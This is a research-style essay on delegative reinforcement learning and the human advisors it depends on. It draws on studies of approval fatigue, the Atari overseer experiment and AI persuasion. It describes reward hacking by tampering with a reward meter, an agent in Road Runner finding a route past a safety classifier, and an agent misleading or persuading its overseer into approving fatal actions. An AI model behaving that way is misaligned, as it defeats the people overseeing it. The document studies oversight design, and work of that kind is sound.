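The agent seldom needs its advisor. By the estimate used earlier for slips, an agent with ten hypotheses and ε = 0.01 delegates about 230,000 times over a horizon of 10¹² rounds. At one decision per second, the horizon lasts about 32,000 years, and the agent delegates once every seven weeks on average.

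However, the theorem limits only the number of questions, not their timing. In the earlier example with the trap, idle and good actions, the agent asks everything at the start. In the comments under *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy explains that this happens only because the example has a single state outside the trap. In a larger world, the agent delegates whenever it reaches a state where its remaining hypotheses differ on what the advisor might do. A ship's autopilot may first meet pack ice after ten years at sea, and the advisor must be available then.

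### Absence where waiting is safe

How much the agent loses while the advisor is absent depends on what the agent can do in the meantime. The following estimate is derived from Kosoy's definitions and is not a published theorem.

Suppose every state has a waiting action that leaves the state unchanged, and the agent knows this. When the agent delegates, the advisor answers with probability q. If the advisor doesn't answer, the agent waits and asks again in the next round. Each delegation then takes 1/q rounds on average, and the agent spends 1/q − 1 of them waiting.

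If a state has value V and reward R, a round of waiting there lowers the value from V to (1−γ)R + γV. The loss is (1−γ)(V−R), which is at most 1−γ, the value of a single round. If the agent delegates D times on average, the extra regret is therefore at most

(1−γ) · D · (1/q − 1)

With 230,000 delegations, q = 0.1 and a horizon of 10¹² rounds, this is about two millionths, which is negligible compared with the regret bound of 0.15 in the worked case. The table shows how the result depends on the horizon.

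| Horizon in rounds | Delegations | Extra regret if q = 0.1 | Average wait that adds 0.01 to the regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 23,000 | 0.002 | 43 rounds |
| 10¹⁰ | 73,000 | 0.00007 | 1,400 rounds |
| 10¹² | 230,000 | 0.000002 | 43,000 rounds |

An agent that plans further ahead can work with a slower advisor, because the number of delegations grows only as the fourth root of the horizon. The advisor in the last row can take up to 43,000 rounds to answer, which is 12 hours if the agent makes one decision per second and 43 seconds if it makes a thousand.

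### Absence where waiting is unsafe

If the agent has no safe way to wait, a single unanswered query can be fatal. In the original two-environment example, an agent that gets no answer in the first round has to guess. If the advisor answers with probability q, the agent's regret is at least (1−q)/2 in one of the environments. For an advisor who answers 99 per cent of the time, this bound is 0.005, and a longer horizon doesn't reduce it. If the agent faces 1,000 such decisions, each with its own unknown fatal option, its chance of surviving them all is below 1 per cent.

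An average response rate is misleading if the advisor's absence and the danger have the same cause. Suppose a drone's radio link works 99.9 per cent of the time and fails only in storms. If the drone meets most of its unfamiliar decisions in storms, then the response rate q is close to zero for the decisions where it needs advice.

Waiting can also be unsafe when nothing seems to be happening. In the hundred-digit lock example, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ in any round. Suppose this danger persists throughout the learning period. Waiting ten rounds for each of 230,000 answers adds about two million rounds and a 0.02 per cent risk of catastrophe. Waiting 43,000 rounds for each answer adds about 10¹⁰ rounds and a 63 per cent risk. Without this danger, the longer waits would have reduced the value by 1 per cent.

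Much therefore depends on when designers require the advisor to be present. A surgical robot can safely pause before the first incision but not with an artery open, so the surgeon should be in the room before the robot starts cutting.

### Fees and fixed budgets

Kosoy's soft-maximiser theorem can accommodate a penalty for each delegation. For the ε-sane theorem, the waiting formula shows that a penalty worth f rounds of reward adds (1−γ) · D · f to the regret, as much as f rounds of waiting. At a horizon of 10¹² rounds, a penalty of 43,000 rounds' reward per delegation would add only 0.01. The soft-maximiser theorem tolerates less, because the number of delegations there grows like t^(2/3), so the penalty adds regret of order f/t^(1/3). At a million rounds that is f/100, ignoring constant factors.

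*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies fees in learning to defer, a branch of machine learning in which a program passes some of its predictions to an expert. The program should ask if doing so lowers the expected loss by more than the fee. The same rule makes sense in a world with traps, provided the loss includes everything that follows. Over a horizon of 10¹² rounds, a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal action means an average loss of a million rounds' reward, so even a very high fee is worth paying. An agent that compared the fee only with the current round's reward would refuse to pay it.

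A cap on the number of questions restricts the agent more than a fee does. Kosoy's agent needs more answers as its horizon grows, but suppose the advisor will answer only 10,000 questions. With ten hypotheses and ε = 0.01, the estimated number of questions, ln N/(ηε), stays within this cap only if η is at least 0.023. Even at that minimum, the upper bound on the chance of discarding the true hypothesis, η(N−1), is 21 per cent, however long the horizon is.

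Another algorithm might use the questions better, but on some problems no algorithm can do well. In the earlier case, where any agent must ask about all 1,000 decisions, an agent limited to 100 questions has a 90 per cent chance of missing the decisive one.

*To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) works out how to allocate a fixed amount of expert feedback, and also questions whether handing over whole decisions is the best use of an expert. In its example, a program sees a patient's vital signs, while the doctor knows the medical history the patient has described. If either decides alone, the decision ignores what the other knows. It can be better for the doctor to report the history and let a single model combine it with the vital signs. Delegation in Kosoy's setting has the same weakness within a single round, since the advisor decides without using what only the agent knows. *The Oversight Game*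 (2025) also starts from limited human capacity, and models the choice of when to apply oversight as a game between the human and the AI.

Research on learning to defer also directly addresses experts who come and go. In the experiments in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), the experts' availability and accuracy both drift. Some experiments assign a penalty of 0.09 to a correct expert answer and 1 to a wrong one, which encourages the program to consult experts, but not all of them on every question.

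These results don't carry over easily to a world with traps, because none of the models combines an intermittent expert with permanent mistakes. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* measures regret against the best choice feasible in each round. If no expert is available in a dangerous round, the comparison policy doesn't have one either, so the absence itself adds nothing to the regret. In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025), the agent asks an expert or guesses, and each new query is independent of the earlier ones, so a wrong guess affects only one answer.

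### An advisor who answers but cannot be trusted

A compromised advisor can do more harm than an absent one, because the agent treats every answer as evidence. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions three ways a human operator's advice could be compromised, each of which leads to a corrupt state. Something may sabotage the channel between the operator and the AI, manipulate the operator, or replace the operator with someone else.

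Kosoy's first treatment of corruption required an advisor that was extremely averse to it. The advisor had to behave as if the agent, once corruption occurred, would do as much harm as possible from then on. Kosoy conceded that this assumption is generally much too strong. By the time corruption occurs, the agent may know the world well enough to notice it and continue without the advisor. Even with only its initial beliefs, the agent could usually do better than the worst possible policy.

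In October 2017 she adapted ε-sanity to the problem. The world starts in an uncorrupt state, and an advisor is locally ε-sane if four conditions hold in every uncorrupt state:

1. No action that the advisor might take can lead to a corrupt state.
2. The advisor takes only safe actions.
3. The advisor takes some near-optimal action with a probability above ε.
4. Some action, even closer to optimal, is certain to keep the world uncorrupt. The advisor need not be the one who takes it.

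Nothing restricts what the advisor does in a corrupt state. The first condition is the most demanding, because it makes advisors responsible for keeping themselves uncorrupted. An operator violates it if they might open an attachment that gives an intruder control of the channel, however good their other decisions are. The fourth condition ensures that staying uncorrupted barely worsens the results. It fails if only a plan that risks corrupting the operator can achieve the best results.

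### Replacing corrupt states with a dead end

Kosoy keeps the agent out of corrupt states by using the dead end described earlier for actions outside the advisor's repertoire. In each hypothesis, a single inescapable state with reward 0 replaces all corrupt states. A locally ε-sane advisor is fully ε-sane in this altered world, so the ordinary theorem applies there, and the agent again earns at least as much in the real world as in the altered one. By the fourth condition, the change lowers the best attainable value by at most order 1−γ, so the regret still shrinks like (1−γ)^(1/4).

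Suppose a factory agent takes its reward from a meter that reads 0.6, and action h would raise the reading to 1. Under the first hypothesis, h is a real improvement, and the advisor takes it in 1 per cent of cases. Under the second, h only tampers with the meter, and the advisor never takes it. The agent can't find out which is true by trying h, because the meter would read 1 either way. Without the replacement, h would count as optimal even under the second hypothesis, and an advisor who refused to tamper would violate the minimum-probability condition. The replacement makes h lead to a reward of 0 under that hypothesis, so the agent delegates until it sees the advisor take h or discards the first hypothesis.

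Kosoy requires two hypotheses to assign the same reward to any situation they both consider uncorrupt. They can therefore disagree about the reward after h only if at least one of them regards that state as corrupt. The agent thus learns from the advisor which readings to trust, but it can't learn an entirely new goal.

A designer could use the same replacement for the advisor's predictable absences. If a delivery vehicle loses its radio link in tunnels, the designer can treat tunnels as dead ends, and the vehicle will take another road. This works if the other road is nearly as good and the advisor never drives into a tunnel. Treating tunnels this way is stricter than necessary, since a vehicle that has already learnt to drive in them no longer needs the radio.

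The method fails if corruption can happen at random. Suppose that in every round, whatever anyone does, an outsider has a one-in-a-billion chance of taking over the advisor's account. Conditions 1 and 4 then fail for every action. In the altered world, every policy reaches the dead end after a billion rounds on average. At a horizon of 10¹² rounds, even the best policy therefore keeps only about 0.1 per cent of the attainable value, so coming close to it is worth very little. In her first treatment, Kosoy listed corruption that depends on unobservable random events among the improvements she left for later.

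### Shah's doubt about reward hacking

In a 2019 discussion under his newsletter, Rohin Shah doubted that delegative RL solves reward hacking, in which an agent obtains a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how people measure it. The agent maximises a given reward function and can't learn a different one. It would avoid places the advisor never explores, but Shah saw little progress in a guarantee that requires the agent to avoid every place where reward hacking could occur.

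Kosoy answered that corruption calls for a different algorithm only in a trivial sense, since the designer replaces the corrupt states and then runs the usual algorithm. She agreed that the algorithm works by never letting the agent enter such states, and asked what was wrong with that. She then asked whether the agent should explore a state in which something had scrambled a person's brain so that the person gave high rewards. Shah agreed that it should not.

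Kosoy then suggested a better objection, which is that real corruption comes in degrees and a real advisor avoids most of it, but not all, and not with certainty. She accepted that her model is extremely simplified in this respect. Shah said this was closer to his objection but not quite it, and turned to whether the agent would have the right hypotheses.

She proposed a "soft" version of the theory, in which the agent's policy must stay close to the advisor's. She wanted to measure closeness with something similar to the infinity-Rényi divergence, which depends on the largest ratio between the probabilities that two policies give to the same action. Suppose the agent may be at most ten times as likely as the advisor to take any given action, and the advisor takes a corrupting action with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per decision. The probability that the agent takes a corrupting action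 is then at most 10⁻⁸ per decision, or 1 per cent over a million decisions.

The limit also restricts how much the agent can improve on the advisor. In the ten-stage task, where the advisor presses the right button 10 per cent of the time, a factor of ten is just enough for the agent to press it every time. If the advisor pressed it 1 per cent of the time, the agent could press it at most 10 per cent of the time. The original theorem has no such restriction, because it assumes that any action the advisor might take is safe, however rarely the advisor takes it.

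Shah also asked whether the approach is any safer than having a human review all of the AI's actions, or whether it only reduces the effort of review. Kosoy more or less agreed that the current version only reduces the effort, provided the reviewer is conservative. The soft version would not divide actions into permitted and forbidden. Kosoy imagined an AI that does everything the advisor would do at their best.

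### Corruption by degrees

In that exchange, Kosoy pointed out that a model of continuous corruption already existed for the setting where only the advisor sees the reward. *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, posted on 30 November 2017, gives such a model (DIRL is short for delegative inverse reinforcement learning). It changes what the soft-maximiser condition measures. In the original condition, the probability of an action had to fall exponentially with the value the action really loses. The new version starts from the advisor's behaviour and defines a reluctance L(a) by

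P(a) = e^(−β·L(a)) · P(a*)

where a* is again the advisor's most likely action. An action that the advisor never takes has infinite reluctance. The condition is that, for any policy, the expected reluctance summed over the whole run must be at least the expected sum of the real losses, apart from a shortfall that vanishes as the horizon grows.

Because only the totals count, the advisor may underrate losses in some states if it overrated losses earlier. It may even become completely unreliable after some event, as long as that event can happen only after someone takes an action the advisor would never take. If the advisor becomes only slightly unreliable, a finite reluctance beforehand is enough.

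For example, suppose the horizon is a million rounds and β is 100,000. A gift from a supplier would make the advisor overlook a loss of one hundredth of a round's reward in every later decision. If the advisor accepts the gift early on, these losses could add up to 1 per cent of the total value. The advisor's reluctance to accept must therefore be 0.01 higher than the gift's direct loss of value requires. Since β multiplies this figure, accepting must be e^(−1000) times as likely as the best action. If the overlooked loss were a thousand times smaller, a factor of e^(−1), or 0.37, would do. The formalism handles gradual corruption, but for anything worse than a very slight bias, the advisor must be almost perfectly averse to whatever causes it.

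The theorem keeps its growth condition on β, but the agent's hypotheses must now also cover how the advisor's reluctance changes in corrupt states.

All these results keep the agent away from corruption, but they don't help it notice when an advisor has become unreliable for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions. Research on learning to defer offers some help. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou and Wynn, 2026) points out that most earlier work assumes an expert of fixed reliability, although fatigue and cognitive biases make human performance vary. Its system uses a sequence model to predict, from how the expert's recent answers turned out, when the expert will be less reliable. In experiments on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection, the system adapted to such changes better than earlier methods.

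A record of outcomes can show that a tired expert is making mistakes, but it is much less useful when the advisor is corrupt. If the reward signal is corrupt too, bad advice may look successful. Someone who has taken over the advisor's account can also answer every harmless question correctly, so that the record shows no bad outcomes until a fatal one occurs.

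## How well human overseers meet the conditions

In delegative RL, a human advisor chooses the action, and the agent learns from that choice. In most research on oversight, people instead approve or block an action that a machine has proposed, so this research gives only indirect evidence about Kosoy's conditions.

Approving an action is probably harder to do safely than taking it oneself. A person can approve a ready-made command with one keystroke, but few people would accidentally type out a command that deletes their company's database. But the agent delegates only when its hypotheses conflict, so the advisor mostly gets unfamiliar decisions, which people handle worst. In one case in the theory, the hundred-digit lock, the advisor does approve or reject what the agent has prepared, and it may confirm a wrong code at most once in 10¹⁰ attempts.

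### Error rates for trained operators

Engineers who assess nuclear plants estimate human error with methods such as HEART, which Jeremy Williams devised in the 1980s. HEART gives each type of task a typical error probability, which the assessor raises for bad conditions such as time pressure. A fairly simple task done quickly or with little attention gets 0.09. A completely familiar task gets 0.0004 if the operator is highly trained, knows what is at stake and has time to correct mistakes. The probability falls to 0.00002 only when the operator responds to a system that accurately reports the state of the plant.

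In the earlier sketch for slips, δ could be at most about 4 × 10⁻⁷ at a horizon of 10⁸ rounds. HEART's error probability for the expert on a familiar task is about a thousand times higher, and its error probability for the operator with accurate automatic support is 50 times higher. But δ includes only errors that do permanent damage. If one error in a thousand does, the expert just meets the limit at 10⁸ rounds and exceeds it by a factor of 100 at 10¹² rounds.

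Even if an operator met the limit, a designer could hardly prove it. To be 95 per cent sure that fatal errors are no more frequent than 4 in 10 million decisions, the designer would have to observe about 7.5 million decisions without a fatal error. An operator making one decision a minute would need roughly 60 years of full-time work to make that many.

### People who click "approve"

Reviewers of proposed actions do far worse. Claude Code, a program made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software for a user and, in its manual mode, asks permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the text of one permission prompt was changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of the testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent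 early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check. The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects. Still, real users also approve 97 per cent of prompts.

An agent that learns from its advisor would learn almost nothing from approvals like these. Suppose people approve 97 per cent of safe commands and 86.4 per cent of dangerous ones. One approval then raises the odds that a command is safe by only 12 per cent. The agent would need about 60 independent approvals to move from even odds to a thousand to one, and a fatal command would destroy it after the first. The agent learns more from a refusal, which multiplies the odds that the command is dangerous by about 4.5.

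The decline within a session is also the kind of fatigue that a fixed table of the advisor's habits leaves out.

### Four hours of Atari

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) was an early test of whether a person can keep a learning agent from ever making a fatal mistake. Two members of the research team watched agents learn three Atari games, which were slowed down so that a person could react. The overseer replaced every catastrophic action with a safe one. The researchers chose what counted as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. After four to four and a half hours, an image classifier trained on the overseer's decisions took over the blocking.

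Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learnt to play well. In Pong the overseer judged some 20,000 observations, at 0.8 seconds each, and 120 of them contained an attempted catastrophe. The overseer caught all 120, but this is a small sample, and an overseer who missed one dangerous action in 50 would still have a 9 per cent chance of doing the same.

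The overseer's task was also easier than an advisor's. Saunders and colleagues used only catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. An ε-sane advisor must avoid actions that lead inevitably to a disaster hundreds of moves later, and must sometimes play well.

Training went less smoothly in Road Runner, where the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. The classifier at first prevented this, but after 16 million frames the agent found a new way to do it by waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the classifier did not recognise the danger. The researchers checked the 20,000 frames they had used for training and found mistakes in their own labels. They spent twenty minutes correcting them and retrained the classifier, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to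 0.0001 per frame. A few careless labels had mattered because the agent kept searching until it found a danger the classifier missed, much as a single mistake in a billion decisions made every action available to Kosoy's original agent.

Saunders and colleagues did not think their method would scale. They estimated the human time required by multiplying the time per observation by the number of observations per attempted catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed to train the classifier. For Pong that is 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. An agent that already avoided most catastrophes would attempt one in about 100,000 observations, and the same calculation gives 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, they expected at least a year. Delegative RL avoids some of this human time because its agent decides when to ask. Saunders and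 colleagues also considered that option, but pointed out that the rule for asking would then have to catch every new kind of catastrophe.

Later accounts of the experiment can overstate its results. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) says it trained agents "without a single catastrophe", but this is true of only two of the three games. The same paper describes similar work in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a safe policy learnt from human demonstrations. Robotics researchers have since built systems that ask for help when a situation looks new or risky, which is close to delegation. But according to *UniIntervene++* (2026), operators in this line of work generally still have to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. Its own design gives all three jobs to a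 second learning system and keeps the human as a backup.

### Whether experts ever pick the best action

The minimum-probability condition requires much less than reliability, but it must hold in every state. Whether an expert meets it therefore depends on the state where they are least likely to find the right move, and an average score is a poor measure of that probability.

The best-known example is a Go move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in 2016, in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. The move astonished the commentators, and AlphaGo estimated that a human would have chosen it about once in 10,000 times. If no other move was as good, an advisor who plays as humans do has an ε below 0.0001 in that position.

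The regret bound in Kosoy's theorem worsens only moderately at such a small probability. In the case worked out earlier, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 made the bound about three times larger. The effect on safety is worse because, in the sketch for slips, the acceptable δ depends on ε. At 10⁸ rounds, the same change lowers the limit on δ from 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4 × 10⁻⁹, so an expert who rarely finds the best move must be a hundred times less likely to make a fatal one.

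Persuasion is a second field where researchers have compared experts with machines that outperform them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and earned bonuses for success. Compared with a control conversation on an unrelated topic, their text conversations moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

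Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and could look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by one point, which may have been chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the AI's average. Seeing better arguments was evidently not enough to make the debaters use them well.

The gap closed only when the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, at which point it did no better than the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. This fits the earlier point about keystrokes and whole plans. No human will ever produce the AI's full reply in a second, so if that reply is one action, ε is practically zero. People do write short messages, but the experiment doesn't show how often a debater chose the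 best one, and ε depends on that.

Some robotics researchers have tried to do without good corrections. *UniIntervene++* describes a method called RLIF, which treats a human's intervention as a penalty and drops the assumption that what the human does next is nearly optimal. The agent then learns from people what to avoid and must find good actions elsewhere. This is sensible if the remaining actions are safe to try, but it doesn't help with an action that nobody takes and that may be fatal.

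### How many questions people can answer

The theorem requires an advisor in every state, and large companies now run many agents at once. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* cites figures Anthropic released in September 2026, which show that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Anthropic's monitors analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month, or about 1.3 million an hour and 45 an hour for each agent.

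The number of questions people have to answer depends on the delegation rate. One rule would be to delegate every irreversible action. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified only 0.8 per cent of nearly a million actions by customers' agents as apparently irreversible. The table applies that share to the internal platform and compares it with other rates. The two rates from the theory come from the earlier estimate for ten hypotheses and ε = 0.01, and assume that all the agents share everything they find out, as if they were one learner.

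| Delegation rate | Questions per hour | People on duty, at one minute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 per cent, all irreversible actions | 10,800 | 179 |
| 23,000 in 10⁸, theory at the shorter horizon | 310 | 5 |
| 1 in 47,000, the share that Anthropic's monitor blocked | 29 | fewer than 1 |
| 230,000 in 10¹², theory at the longer horizon | 0.3 | fewer than 1 |

A company would need about 750 employees on 40-hour weeks to keep 179 people on duty day and night, which is expensive but possible. It is less realistic to assume that each answer takes one minute, because the person would have to understand what one of 30,000 agents is doing before choosing its next step. If each answer took half an hour, the first row would require more than 5,000 people on duty and the second about 155.

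People at Anthropic currently see very little of this activity. Mint puts the number of cases that reach them at about 50 a week, or 0.3 an hour, the same rate as in the last row. But these cases come from a system that examines records after the agents have acted, whereas an advisor has to choose beforehand. An automatic monitor checks each action before the agent takes it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of doubling output per engineer with AI. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

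The reviewers mostly coped by looking less closely. The share of changes that humans reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share they commented on in writing fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The amount of careful review seems to have stayed nearly constant as demand grew.

Even so, the share of changes that the company undid did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but warn that the measure misses some defects and all effects on how easy the code is to maintain. It is even less reassuring for delegative RL, because a change that someone can undo is not a trap. A reviewer who approves changes without reading them can go years with few of them undone.

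Experienced users of Claude Code are less likely to approve each step. Anthropic found that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The share of turns in which users interrupt it also rises with experience, from 5 to about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed. That makes sense when mistakes are recoverable, but when a single action can be fatal, an interruption comes too late.

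The same study describes the closest thing to delegation in everyday use, which is Claude Code stopping to ask the user a question. On complex tasks, it does this more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), and only 11 per cent of stops are requests for approval. People are therefore already answering questions that a machine chose to ask. The safety of delegation depends on the agent stopping at the right moments, and Anthropic concedes that Claude may not be doing so.

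### Advisors who can be talked round

A careful, skilled and present advisor may still change their mind because the agent has influenced them. The diary, for example, gave the agent a way to present every argument for a plan and none against it. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this would persuade many people.

Four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 members of the public. In the experiments on opinions, each participant rated a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on which group the human belonged to.

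In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The number of checkable claims per conversation best predicted a persuader's success. An unrestricted AI made about 37, and one held to human speed made 12. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. Participants also hardly noticed inaccuracy, as their sense that the persuader had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of false claims. An advisor with the same weakness would give more weight to a long one-sided diary entry than to a short honest one.

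An agent may not need to know its advisor well to manipulate them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports mixed evidence on tailoring messages to individuals, with one study finding large benefits and another finding small ones.

The participants in these experiments were ordinary people with no special knowledge and nothing at stake, and nobody had told them to guard against manipulation. Shifting someone's opinion about a policy by a dozen points is also very different from getting them to approve something fatal. So the experiments don't measure how often an AI could corrupt a trained overseer. But they make it hard to assume that the probability is as low as Kosoy's treatment of corruption requires. That treatment assumes that no action the advisor might take can lead to a corrupt state.

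The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers no longer detected any effect of the AI on a new decision about giving. A misled overseer may therefore recover. But a delegated action takes effect immediately, so the agent would need to mislead its advisor only until the advisor decides.

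### What could make people better advisors

Adding a second operator could bring the probability of a fatal slip within the limit of 4 × 10⁻⁷. If two operators each err fatally with probability 0.0004, independently of each other, the probability that both choose the same fatal action is at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁷.

The rule also suppresses good actions. If each operator finds the best action only once in a hundred times, and nothing happens unless both choose it independently, ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. The limit on δ then falls to 4 × 10⁻⁹, and the pair misses it by a factor of 40. It is better for one person to choose and the other only to veto, which leaves ε almost unchanged. But the second person then has to review proposed actions better than Anthropic's testers did. Both arrangements take twice as much of people's time and need a safe way to wait when the two disagree.

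More time to think should reduce errors of judgement. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject only 3 per cent of permission prompts but 39 per cent of the plans it shows them. Some of those rejections will reflect taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read a plan before they answer. An advisor who makes fewer decisions, each about a larger step, might stay alert for longer. But larger steps lower ε, as in the ten-stage task, unless the advisor can recognise a good plan that someone else has written. Long deliberation also requires that the situation not change in the meantime.

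Machine help gives the largest measured improvement. In the experiment with the planted commands, Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 89.0 per cent of them. The human testers caught 13.6 per cent of all the planted commands, but only six of the 116 that auto mode let through, or about 5 per cent. The commands auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so the human and machine errors were not independent, and adding the human raised the total only to 89.6 per cent.

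Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about software and AI, agrees that an automatic check is better than constant prompts but points to the 11 per cent it missed. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In a test by an outside firm, none of 720 such attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with auto mode on. If the true success rate were 0.4 per cent, a test of that size would still record no successes about one time in 18, and a determined attacker can try more than 720 times.

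The check also returns to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so a person who has not been paying attention takes over when something is probably wrong. Because the check only blocks actions and never supplies a good one, it does not help meet the minimum-probability condition. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

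An AI assistant could also propose good actions, raising ε above what the human could achieve alone. The safety condition would then apply to the human and the assistant together. If the assistant shares the agent's blind spots, or can persuade the human as easily as the systems in Hackenburg's experiments persuaded the public, the advisor is less likely to stay trustworthy. Limiting the assistant to short messages at human speed would remove its advantage over the best debaters, but those debaters were still quite persuasive.

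### Why narrow tasks may be within reach

The figures so far compare ordinary human performance with the demands of tasks that have very long horizons and a fair amount of uncertainty. A task with a shorter horizon and fewer unknowns demands much less of the advisor.

Suppose a machine doses chemicals through one of two valves, and the only open question is which valve is safe to use. The operator does this work every day and picks the right valve more than half the time, and otherwise waits or, very rarely, opens the wrong one. There are two hypotheses, ε is 0.5, and the horizon is a million rounds. The sketch for slips then gives

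δ ≈ 0.5 × 0.001 / 0.69 ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁴

HEART's error probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ for an expert on a familiar task is below this limit even if every error is fatal. The agent would need about 44 answers, which would take less than an hour at one a minute, and the total risk from slips would be just under 2 per cent.

The other conditions are easier to meet here too. The operator is already at the machine, and the process can stop while they think. The agent needs no channel for arguments, because the operator can see the valves. Forty-four questions are too few to cause much of the fatigue that appeared after 50 prompts, and each requires a decision, so the operator can't answer by approving a default.

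The Pong experiment supports this case. A few hours of human attention were enough to prevent every catastrophe, and the resulting classifier then protected other agents, including one that Saunders and colleagues had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Designers can also often simplify a task. If fewer than one action in a hundred is irreversible, as among Anthropic's customers, they can physically disable most of the irreversible ones and have the advisor concentrate on the rest.

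The weak point is that the task must be very narrow. If there are ten hypotheses and ten actions instead of two valves, Kosoy's regret bound at a million rounds is above 1 even for this excellent operator, assuming that C is 1 and recoverable mistakes do no lasting harm. Road Runner is a small, well-defined game, yet its agent still found a way to die that the overseers' labels had not covered. HEART's low figures also describe trained people who know the right action and occasionally fail to carry it out. If the whole trade wrongly believes that a valve is safe, practice only makes the operator open it more consistently.
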